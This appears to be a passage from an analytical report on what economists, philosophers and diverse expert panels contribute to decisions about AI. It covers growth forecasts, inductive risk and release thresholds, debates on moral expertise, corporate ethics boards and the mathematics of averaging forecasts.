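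Early data have not settled whether AI is raising productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, puts American productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average for the past decade, and thinks AI is now contributing to it. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* objects that spending on data centres could explain much of the GDP growth he cites, and points out that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. Federal Reserve Board staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effects on productivity appear small so far, and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI.

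### What economists expect if AI advances rapidly

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants spent an average of eight hours on the questions. They forecast how they expected the economy to turn out, and then how it would turn out if AI progress by 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid.

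In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. On average, the economists gave this scenario a probability of 14%, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%. The table shows each group's median forecast of average annual GDP growth over the five years up to each date.

| Group | 2030, all things considered | 2030, rapid AI progress | 2050, all things considered | 2050, rapid AI progress |
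|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Government and private forecasters typically expect growth of about 2% through 2030, so 2.5% is fairly optimistic. But even the economists' forecast for rapid progress is below the 4.06% that the United States averaged between 1951 and 1973. In their written explanations, economists cited the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

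There is wide uncertainty around the medians. For 2050 under rapid progress, the economists typically gave a 10% chance that growth would be below 1% and a 10% chance that it would be above 7%.

With rapid progress, the economists expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth, up from 71%. They still expected the median household to be better off, with an inflation-adjusted income of $100,000 in 2050, compared with about $93,000 in their all-things-considered forecast.

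Karger and colleagues attribute the loss of around 10 million jobs to AI by comparing the rapid scenario with the slow one, though they acknowledge that the two would probably differ in other ways.

The survey reflects the views of people willing to spend a day on it. Only about 3% of the experts invited completed it, and the economists who did were younger and less cited than those who did not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* calls the participants "69 leading economists", but only two came from the group the researchers recruited for being well known.

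Economists and the public made similar growth forecasts but wanted different policies. Among the economists, 72% supported retraining for displaced workers, but only 14% supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public. The economists expected the guarantee to bring more people into the workforce than any other policy in the survey, so those who opposed it must have had other reasons. A minister should ask about those reasons, because some may concern costs, on which economists have expertise, and others may be political preferences.

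### Why the forecasts differ

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic future because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this claim with a variance decomposition, which divides the spread in a set of forecasts among its sources. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers, merged the slow and moderate scenarios, and pooled the distributions. For GDP growth in 2030, the spread came from four sources.

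| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely each scenario is | 0.3% |

Disagreement about economic effects therefore contributed about 50 times as much as disagreement about the pace of AI. This seems to be because economists' estimates of the chance of rapid progress differed too little to change their growth forecasts much. The middle half of them put that chance between about 7% and 20%. The median growth forecast was 1.3 percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, so moving from 7% to 20% would change an economist's overall forecast by less than 0.2 points. But when economists had to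 assume rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a gap of 1.6 points.

The economists disagreed about how fast AI would progress. The middle half put the chance of slow progress anywhere between 17% and 60%. This disagreement hardly affected their growth forecasts because most thought that even rapid progress would raise growth only a little.

Forecasters who expected larger effects from rapid progress could produce the opposite result, with disagreement about its odds mattering more than disagreement about growth within a scenario. Karger and colleagues illustrate their method with two imaginary forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% with it and 2% without it. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% with it and 2.4% without it. Disagreement about the odds accounts for 11% of the spread in this example, and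 disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 3%.

The method also overstates the economic disagreement somewhat. Two economists may agree about the effects of slow and moderate progress but disagree about which is more likely. Because the researchers merged those scenarios, they count this as a disagreement about economic effects. The error is probably small, since the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have imagined different AI abilities when they read the same scenario.

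A finance ministry that wants to know how AI will affect growth should therefore invite economists as well as AI researchers. It should choose economists who disagree about how quickly companies adopt technology and whether new jobs will replace old ones, and ask everyone to assume the same AI capabilities. Managers who have tried to introduce AI could say which obstacles are real. The ministry will still need a budget that works across a wide range of growth rates, because most of the spread in forecasts came from each economist's own uncertainty, which inviting more people won't remove.

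### Economists inside developers, central banks and governments

OpenAI appointed its first chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, in 2024, and Anthropic's researchers publish an index of the tasks people use Claude for. Outsiders can't easily collect this usage data. But a developer decides which results to publish, and it benefits if the public believes that AI raises productivity without destroying jobs.

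Central banks need to know whether AI is raising productivity, because faster productivity growth lets an economy expand with less risk of inflation. Governments need growth forecasts to predict tax revenue. Arnon's group has made a very preliminary estimate that AI could reduce American deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035. Karger and colleagues took their project to a seminar at the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget forecasts for Congress. Neither the estimate nor the seminar shows that a legislator changed a decision.

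In 1996 some Federal Reserve officials wanted to raise interest rates because unemployment was low. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, suspected that official statistics were missing productivity gains from computers. Staff economists broke the figures down by industry and found that they implied productivity had been falling for years in many services, which was hard to believe. The rate-setting committee left rates unchanged that September, and later data showed that productivity growth had picked up.

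The other decision was how to design a market. When the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, began auctioning radio spectrum in 1994, it used a format that economists had proposed, in which companies bid on many licences at once over several rounds. Two of those economists, Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, were advising a telephone company that wanted to bid, but the format worked well and regulators in other countries copied it. In both cases the economists answered a specific question for officials who had to decide soon, and such an answer is easier to act on than a growth forecast for 2050.

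### Anchoring on past technologies

Critics say economists rely too heavily on evidence from earlier technologies. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) calls most estimates of AI-driven growth conservative because they use historical data that largely group AI with information technology in general. Karger and colleagues suspect that their participants may have stayed too close to the historical data the survey showed them. Some economists in the survey doubted that a developed country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever had, but an economist using the same reasoning in 1750 would have ruled out the growth of the next two centuries.

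Defenders reply that history is the best evidence of how quickly companies change. According to Inc. Russia, Acemoglu points out that New York and London had central power stations in the early 1880s, but only half of factories and homes used electricity in the 1920s. Arnon finds that 40% to 50% of workers typically use a major new workplace technology ten years after its introduction, and that generative AI has spread only somewhat faster than earlier technologies.

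The reply is convincing about adoption but less so about capability. Electricity couldn't redesign a factory or retrain its workers, whereas advanced AI might eventually do part of both. A minister could ask an economist which inputs to an estimate come from history, and how the estimate would change if companies adopted AI twice as fast. The economist should also say in advance what evidence, such as a certain level of use by 2028, would show that the comparison with electricity doesn't hold.

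## What philosophers and ethicists add

An economist can estimate the cost of delaying a new AI model, and a tester can estimate how likely the model is to cause a disaster. A regulator with both estimates still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Philosophers can show where such value judgements enter a decision and what each implies. It is much less clear that their own moral judgements deserve extra weight.

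### How sure is sure enough

Evidence never fully proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

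Rudner wondered how confident the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

A regulator deciding whether to release an AI model faces the same problem. Let D be the loss from needlessly delaying a safe model and H the loss from a disaster, and suppose that releasing a safe model or withholding a dangerous one causes no loss. If p is the probability of disaster, the expected loss is p × H from releasing the model and (1 − p) × D from withholding it. Releasing it has the lower expected loss when p is below D/(D + H).

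| Cost of a disaster, compared with needless delay | Release only if the probability of disaster is below | Decision if testers estimate 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.1% | Release |
| 32 times | 3.0% | About even |
| 100 times | 1.0% | Withhold |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | Withhold |

Two officials can therefore accept the testers' estimate of 3% and make opposite decisions. More testing would lead them to agree only if it moved the estimate below 1% or above 9%. Otherwise they need to discuss why one of them thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad as the other does.

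The health insurer can use the same formula to decide when GPT-6.2 Astra may refuse a claim without a human check. Suppose a check costs $20 and a wrongly refused claim does $2,000 of harm, mostly to the customer. The insurer should skip the check only if the chance of a wrong refusal is below 20/2,020, or about 1%. If the directors count only the company's own loss, the $180 it spends on handling a complaint, the threshold rises to 10% even though the model is no more accurate.

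The formula also contains moral assumptions. It adds up losses regardless of who bears them, although the developer bears much of the loss from delay and the public would bear much of the loss from a disaster. Someone who thinks it wrong to expose people to a grave danger without their consent would reject the calculation, however small p is. The formula leaves out intermediate options, such as a limited release, that might reduce H.

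### Value judgements inside the evidence

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner that scientists need only report probabilities and can leave the decision to others, so the testers would report 3% and the officials would apply their own thresholds. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct, which raises the same problem again. That answer isn't fully convincing, because a tester can report a rough figure with a wide range and remain ready to revise it. Isaac Levi, another critic, distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding how to act, and thought only the latter requires ethical values.

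Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, made a better case by looking at the choices scientists make before they have a probability to report. Her example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical of dioxins, a group of toxic industrial pollutants. They gave rats dioxin for two years and examined the rats' livers for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results. A pathologist re-examined the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and seven more did so in 1990 for the paper industry. Each reading produced different tumour counts. The seven pathologists often disagreed and decided by majority vote, and Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their review.

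A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin. If she calls them all cancerous, regulators may impose needless costs on industry. Scientists often prevent bias by hiding which animals received which dose, but that couldn't fully work here because liver damage on the slides showed which rats had received the two higher doses. Most of the borderline growths came from those rats.

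Researchers make a similar choice when they set the size of an experiment. The Dow study had 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a rise of one percentage point in the cancer rate. Larger groups would have reduced both missed cancers and false alarms, but a two-year study of only 200 rats cost about $3 million. AI testers have to make the same compromise. If a model behaves dangerously in 1% of runs, a tester who runs it 50 times has about a 60% chance of never seeing that behavior.

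Douglas thinks scientists must not bend their results to suit their values. Fear of a disaster can be a reason to demand more evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence that a disaster is likely. The philosopher Ernan McMullin wanted the people who use science to weigh the consequences of error, but Douglas replies that they can't weigh a choice nobody has told them about.

The regulator could therefore ask testers how they classified borderline results, and what their estimate would have been if they had classified them the other way. If the estimate would have risen from 3% to 10%, the official who would have released the model at 3% should withhold it. A philosopher may be good at noticing such choices, but would usually need a tester to say which ones mattered.

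### Three ways ethicists have helped

Ethicists can clarify a term that people use in different senses. In a 2020 paper, Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, distinguished six things an AI system could be "aligned" with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. If a claims handler at the insurer tells the model to find grounds for refusing a claim, the model could follow the instruction exactly and still miss her intention, which was to find only valid grounds. A supplier's promise of an "aligned" model therefore means very little unless the contract specifies what the model is aligned with.

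They can also expose a trade-off hidden in a technical figure. In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern advised the British government to cut greenhouse gas emissions quickly, while the American economist William Nordhaus favoured more gradual cuts. Much of their disagreement came from the discount rate, which converts future costs into present ones. Stern used about 1.4% a year and Nordhaus about 6%. $1 trillion of damage in a hundred years counts as about $250 billion today at Stern's rate and about $3 billion at Nordhaus's. In 2008 the philosopher John Broome, who had trained as an economist, explained that the rate depends partly on an ethical judgement about how much the wellbeing of future people matters. His explanation didn't end the disagreement, but a minister who has read it knows to ask which rate an adviser used and why.

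The third kind of help is drafting a rule that people with different values can accept. In 1982 the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to examine fertility treatment and research on human embryos. Some people believed that an embryo deserved full protection from the moment of fertilisation, and others thought research could save many lives. The committee asked how people should treat embryos, without trying to settle when a human life becomes a person. In 1984 it recommended allowing research under licence for up to 14 days after fertilisation.

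The committee chose 14 days because the primitive streak, the first visible sign of the body's main axis, appears at about day 15. After that, an embryo normally can't split into twins. Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist on the committee, explained this to the other members. The biology gave them a reason to choose a point near day 14, but it couldn't establish that the point mattered morally. Warnock also wanted an enforceable limit that laboratories could follow by counting days.

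Seven of the 16 members objected to the compromise. Three opposed all research on embryos, four opposed creating embryos for research, and the report printed their reasons. Parliament put the limit into law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it. The rule was easier to accept because for decades nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. When researchers kept embryos alive for 13 days in 2016, scientists began to press for a longer limit.

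A legislator could apply Warnock's method to AI by setting a limit that inspectors can measure and publishing dissenters' objections. The limit would need more frequent review, though, because AI models, unlike embryos, don't develop at the same speed every year.

### The case for and against moral expertise

Philosophers can make these contributions without being better than other people at telling right from wrong, though Peter Singer argued in 1972 that they probably are. In the version reprinted in *Writings on an Ethical Life*, he says that to answer a moral question well, a person must gather information, decide which of it is relevant, combine it with a basic moral position and guard against her own biases. Because this is difficult, he argues, someone who knows moral concepts and arguments and has plenty of time should reach a soundly based conclusion more often than someone without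 these advantages. He concludes that moral expertise is possible.

The premise about information gives philosophers little advantage in practice. An ethicist advising the insurer would learn about wrongly refused claims from staff and customers, who know more about them. *How moral philosophers can help society* (Mintz-Woo, 2025) quotes the philosopher Kai Nielsen, who denied that philosophers have any tool for social problems that lawyers, historians or novelists lack.

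Mintz-Woo also objects to the premise about time. A good chess player often needs less time than a beginner, so time to think can help a person become an expert but doesn't make her one. Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, defends the premise by comparing a person with her future self. Most people who spend weeks considering whether to accept a morally doubtful job expect to judge the question better at the end. Philosophers spend far longer on moral questions, know the existing arguments and face criticism from colleagues. Lohmar infers that philosophers' moral judgments are more reliable than the average person's.

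The comparison shows that preparation helps, but not how much. A forecaster who spends weeks on a question eventually gets a score, but nobody can score a moral judgement because there is no known answer to check it against. So the insurer can't tell whether an ethicist's years of study have improved his judgement or only made him better at defending it.

Gesang (2010), in *Are Moral Philosophers Moral Experts?*, defines a moral expert as someone whose judgements are correct with high probability and for the right reasons, a stricter definition than Singer's argument needs. Whether such people exist depends on how moral judgements are justified. Gesang defends a version of the coherence theory, which holds that a judgement is justified by how well it fits with a person's other judgements and principles. Training in argument should help people achieve that fit. But a consistent set of beliefs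 can still be wrong, and Gesang calls moral philosophers only "semi-experts".

Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, rejects four common arguments against moral expertise: that philosophers disagree too much, that nobody can identify the experts, that morality isn't objective, and that ordinary people don't follow expert moral advice. He argues instead that modern moral philosophers have no special source of moral knowledge, because they ultimately base their theories on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already know and live by.

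The conclusion seems too strong. Even if everyone in an office knows how to add, an accountant can still find an error in the books. Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard*, also rejects the argument from common-sense morality. Archard allows that philosophers may have limited expertise, because only they can fully develop a set of moral judgements. But he doesn't want others to defer to them, because he thinks people should make their own moral decisions and democracies should settle public ones together.

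That last point holds even if Singer is right. Davis notes in *How Applied Should Applied Ethics Be?* that all four contributions to this debate in the journal *Bioethics* treated moral expertise partly as authority to tell people what they should do. But an adviser can be skilled without that authority. A doctor may know far more than the patient about an operation but still has to ask for consent.

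Mintz-Woo's distinction between strong and weak moral experts is more useful to a board. A strong expert knows the correct moral position and draws true conclusions from it, while a weak expert knows several positions that might be correct and can say what follows from each. Directors have no reliable way to find a strong expert, but they can test a weak one by asking the expert to argue for a view he or she rejects, and then asking people who hold that view whether the expert described it accurately.

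In *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, most respondents believed that moral expertise exists. Philosophers have a stake in that answer, however, and the respondents disagreed about what the expertise consists of.

### Judgements that change with the order of the questions

Researchers can test Singer's premise about bias. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups the same moral puzzles in different orders. The order changed the philosophers' answers about as much as the other groups'. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

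*Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) describes their larger experiment, with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one puzzle, Switch, someone diverted a runaway boxcar from five people onto a track where it would kill one. In another, Push, someone saved the five by pushing a hiker in front of the boxcar. Participants rated how good or bad each action was. Only 24% gave both actions the same rating if they saw Switch first, compared with 45% if they saw Push first. The order affected the philosophers no less than the others, and the ethics specialists among them showed no sign of being more stable.

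The wording of a choice had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a safe programme and a risky one for responding to a disaster. In one example, a disease was expected to kill 800 people. The safe programme would save 200 of them, and the risky one had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. The table shows how many participants chose the risky programme in the first such question they saw.

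| Group | Described as lives saved | Described as deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% |

Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took roughly twice as long, but the wording and order of the cases affected them just as much. Philosophers who said they were experts on these puzzles, or had held a stable opinion before the experiment, were no less affected. Experts in other fields are susceptible too. In earlier research that Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite, wording swayed intelligence analysts more than college students.

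The effect of puzzle order on the principles philosophers endorse is less certain. One well-known principle holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. In 2012, the share of philosophers who endorsed it differed by 16 percentage points depending on the order of the puzzles. In the later experiment, the shares were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

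The experiments also did not test the kind of work ethicists usually do for a committee. Even the participants told to reflect typically spent less than two minutes on each puzzle, while an ethicist writing a report may spend months on one question and revise the draft after criticism. Schwitzgebel and Cushman would not expect the leading writers on such puzzles to change their verdicts when the order of the puzzles changes. Kauppinen defends the standard methods of moral philosophy against this evidence in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, partly by questioning what it takes to use thought experiments expertly.

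Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, report a later study of five ways of framing a moral choice. Overall, framing affected both moral philosophers and laypeople, with no statistically significant difference between the groups. Philosophers did seem to resist one simple change of wording, between saving five swimmers and killing a fisherman. But Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledge that even laypeople's response to that change would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests.

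These results are a good reason to distrust an ethicist who says only that a policy seems wrong, but less reason to distrust one who sets out an argument, because other people can check each step. The insurer could reduce the problem by describing the model's performance both as 9,800 claims handled correctly and as 200 handled wrongly, and asking the ethicist and the directors whether their answers change.

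### Outside councils and philosophers on the payroll

Good ethical advice may still have no effect if the adviser can't find out what a company plans, tell the public about it or stop it. On 26 March 2019, Google announced an outside council on AI ethics. It planned four meetings that year and a published summary of the discussions, but gave the council no power to block a product. The eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against James's appointment because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

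Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, created an AI ethics board in 2018. Its members saw product plans before the public did and published their own reports. In 2019 they advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to do so at that time. In 2022 they voted 8 to 4 against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced it would develop such drones for use in schools. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

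The resignations showed the limits of an advisory vote, since the company announced a more ambitious project soon after losing one. But they also gave the public an unusually clear account of the dispute. They may not have caused the pause, as public criticism was already strong. The board's earlier success was also temporary, because police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition in December 2025.

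Anthropic's philosophers work much closer to the product. Amanda Askell leads the company's work on Claude's character and is the main author of the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have. Another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, wrote significant parts of it. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, so the two philosophers' choices can affect how a model answers millions of people.

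Parts of the constitution resemble the threshold calculation. It lists how likely, severe and reversible a harm would be among the things Claude should consider. It also suggests imagining the same message from a thousand different users, because a reply that is harmless for nearly all of them may still help one to do something terrible. For a few extreme harms, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties, it sets absolute limits that apply without any weighing of costs and benefits. The philosophers have therefore helped to decide where a fixed limit should replace that weighing, as the Warnock Committee did with its 14-day limit.

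This influence has limits. Training doesn't guarantee that a model will behave as the constitution describes, and the constitution doesn't cover some models Anthropic trains for specialised uses. A philosopher who shapes how Claude answers questions also may not have a say in whether Anthropic releases the next model.

Google DeepMind's philosophers are better known for research. In 2024, Gabriel led a long report on the ethics of AI assistants, with dozens of co-authors from inside and outside the company. It covered problems such as manipulation, emotional dependence and assistants that serve their developer at the user's expense. He also worked on a 2023 study in which people chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group with a shared task. Participants were more likely to choose a principle that helped the worse-off members when they didn't know whether they would be among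 them. This is a way of finding rules that people with different interests might accept, though a simple game can't show whether they would accept the same rule for their own jobs or medical care.

The published work shows what these researchers think, but little about which products Google changed because of it. Google can also restrict what its researchers publish. In December 2020, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led its ethical AI team, left Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, but she said she was fired. Her team was separate from DeepMind, but the same parent company now controls the work of both.

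| Arrangement | Access | Power to publish | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's outside council, 2019 | None in practice, because it never met | Google planned to publish a summary | None |
| Axon's outside board, 2018–22 | Briefings on planned products, as the company chose | Its own reports, and public resignation | None, though Axon followed some of its advice |
| Philosophers at Anthropic | Direct work on how models behave | Substantial published work, with the company's agreement | No publicly known veto |
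| Philosophers at Google DeepMind | Close contact with researchers and unreleased systems | Many research papers, subject to company review | No publicly known veto |

Outside advisers are freer to criticise a company, but its employees are more likely to learn of problems in time. Neither role includes the power to delay a release, though some board committees have it. A developer could get both advantages by letting its own philosophers take concerns directly to such a committee and giving outside ethicists a contractual right to publish after a short security review.

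### The charge of ethics washing

Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company or government advertises its concern for ethics to avoid binding rules. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge about a European Commission advisory group to which he had belonged. He said that only four of its 52 members were ethicists. He had helped draft a list of AI uses that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. Other members insisted on removing the phrase "red lines", and the final guidelines described these uses only as critical concerns.

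Google's history supports a similar suspicion about voluntary commitments. In 2018, after employees protested its work on a military drone project, the company promised not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed those promises in February 2025. No law required Google to keep them, and no one outside its leadership, including its ethicists, could make it do so.

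The legal scholar Elettra Bietti replied in 2020 that critics of ethics washing can go too far and dismiss moral philosophy itself. A company's misuse of an argument doesn't show that the argument is bad. Weak guidelines can also lead to stronger rules. The EU's AI Act of 2024 banned some forms of social scoring, one of the practices on Metzinger's list, although it does not cover military uses of AI. His group may have influenced that ban, but legislators had other reasons to adopt it.

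Anthropic's constitution says that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. A company that only wanted good publicity might have left this out. A sceptic can answer that Anthropic gives up nothing by admitting it, because it goes on building and selling the models.

Better evidence would be a decision that cost the company money and that its ethicists had demonstrably changed. Confidentiality often hides such decisions from outsiders. A company could still publish the advice it rejected, with its reasons, once any security risk had passed. Outsiders know about the 8 to 4 vote on Axon's drones because the people who lost the argument were free to talk about it.

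## Choosing a panel: different disciplines, shared errors and conflicts of interest

A board or ministry that consults several professions gets advice on more parts of its decision. When several advisers estimate the same number, their mistakes may also partly cancel out. They cancel less when the advisers make the same mistakes, as people with similar training, data or employers often do.

### Why an average can beat the people behind it

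Suppose the insurer's directors want to know how many of 1,000 old claims GPT-6.2 Astra will misread. A machine-learning researcher says 10, a claims manager says 30 and an auditor says 50. In a trial, the model misreads 40. Their estimates are off by 30, 10 and 10, so the average squared error is (900 + 100 + 100)/3 ≈ 367. The average of the three estimates is 30, which has a squared error of 100.

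The difference of 267 is the spread of the estimates, or their average squared distance from their own mean: (400 + 0 + 400)/3 ≈ 267. This is not a coincidence. Let t be the true value, x an adviser's estimate and m the mean of all the estimates. Each adviser's error has two parts:

x − t = (x − m) + (m − t)

Squaring both sides gives (x − t)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)². When we average this over all the advisers, the middle term disappears, because the distances of the estimates above and below their mean add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

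(m − t)² = average of (x − t)² − average of (x − m)²

The squared error of the average therefore equals the average squared error minus the spread, here 367 − 267 = 100.

Page (2007) calls this the Diversity Prediction Theorem in *Making the Difference*. His example is seven commentators who predicted the order in which American football teams would pick a dozen new players in 2005. Their squared errors averaged 137.3 and the spread of their predictions was 102.9, so their combined prediction had a squared error of 34.4, the difference between the two. The best commentator had a squared error of 75.

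The average won't always beat the best adviser. The claims manager and the auditor each missed by 10, as did the average. But the directors couldn't have known in advance that the researcher would be the one to miss by 30.

### Ten advisers with the same blind spot

Averaging helps less when errors are correlated, so that advisers tend to guess too high or too low together. Suppose that each of n advisers is right on average, that their errors have variance σ², and that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The sum of the errors then has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

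σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

The table shows this as a multiple of σ², the expected squared error of one adviser.

| Number of advisers | No correlation | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 |

Ten advisers whose errors correlate at 0.5 do slightly worse than two whose errors are independent, and even a thousand of them would not do better than those two.

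Mixing professions can lower the correlation between advisers' errors. Suppose five of the ten advisers are economists and five are engineers, and that errors correlate at 0.5 within each profession but not between them. The variance of the average falls to 0.30σ², from 0.55σ² when all ten share a profession. If the variance of the engineers' errors were 50% larger than that of the economists', the variance of the average would still be only about 0.38σ². A board can therefore gain by replacing some of its most accurate advisers with less accurate people who make different mistakes. The gain could be smaller in practice, because both professions may rely on the same published test scores.

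The formula also assumes that the advisers have no bias in common, and averaging can't remove a shared bias. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, both experts and superforecasters badly underestimated AI, so any mixture of the two would have erred in the same direction.

Page concludes that diversity matters "just as much as individual ability". The two terms have equal weight in the identity, but changing a panel to increase its spread usually changes its average error too. If the insurer adds a fourth adviser who knows nothing about the model and guesses 200, the spread rises from 267 to about 5,619. The average squared error rises even more, from 367 to 6,675, so the squared error of the panel's average rises from 100 to about 1,056. Page accepts that the diversity has to be relevant, and he wouldn't ask a car company's engineers to predict the Oscars.

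The identity applies only to estimates of something that has a true value. If one director would tolerate 10 wrongly refused claims a year and another would tolerate 50, no later count can show that the average, 30, was correct, so they have to argue about the limit or vote on it.

### The claim that diversity beats ability

Hong and Page (2004) make a stronger claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They simulated problem-solvers searching for the highest value among 2,000 points. Each problem-solver was a rule of three step lengths between 1 and 20. It moved forward by one of those steps whenever this led to a higher value, and stopped when none of the three did. There were 6,840 possible rules, and a group of ten chosen at random usually found higher values than a group of the ten that performed best alone.

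This happens because the best rules tend to resemble each other and get stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also offered a mathematical proof. In Page's summary, the result holds if the problem is hard, everyone has some relevant skill, someone can always improve on an imperfect answer, and a fairly large team comes from a much larger pool.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson rejected both the proof and its use as advice on hiring. Her paper *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) shows that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. The theorem assumes that the whole pool working together always finds the best answer, that no single member always does, and that copies of one member achieve no more than the original. She illustrates the proof with a die whose faces stand for six problem-solvers. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six, and a group with all six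 always succeeds. Among 10,000 throws, the best fifty will almost certainly be copies of one problem-solver, and that group sometimes fails. But an employer can't hire fifty copies of one applicant, and fifty people with the same degree don't all think identically.

Thompson also reran the simulation. Random groups beat the best performers again, but groups built to be as different as possible did worse than the median random group. She concludes that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists have known about for decades.

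Her criticism defeats the proof, but it doesn't show that mixed panels are useless. A later replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models can't reliably show when. The kind of task seems to matter. According to the research reviewed in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity matters more than ability when a group estimates a quantity, while ability usually matters more when the group solves a hard technical or mathematical problem. The insurer should therefore hire the best engineer it can find to repair its claims database, but ask people with different backgrounds how many errors its staff will miss.

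### What happens in real teams

Studies of working teams have found much smaller benefits than the simulation suggests. A 2009 meta-analysis by Aparna Joshi and Hyuntak Roh, which pooled studies covering 8,757 teams, found a correlation of about 0.04 between performance and job-related differences such as occupation and education. A correlation of that size accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in performance. A much larger review by Lukas Wallrich and colleagues in 2024 also found positive correlations below 0.1 for job-related diversity.

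The effects in some settings may be larger than these averages. Joshi and Roh found that the effects doubled or tripled once they took industry, occupation and type of team into account. Most of the teams also had to work together every day, which differences in vocabulary and habits can make harder. A panel that meets twice to estimate a number has less to coordinate. Still, inviting four professions probably won't by itself give a board a much better answer.

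Experiments provide stronger evidence about discussion. The Good Judgment Project took part in a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies. Tetlock (2015), in *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, analyses more than 150,000 of its forecasts, made by 743 people about 199 events. The project assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to online teams, where they could share information and explain their reasoning. It also trained some of them in probability. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found that both teamwork and training improved accuracy.

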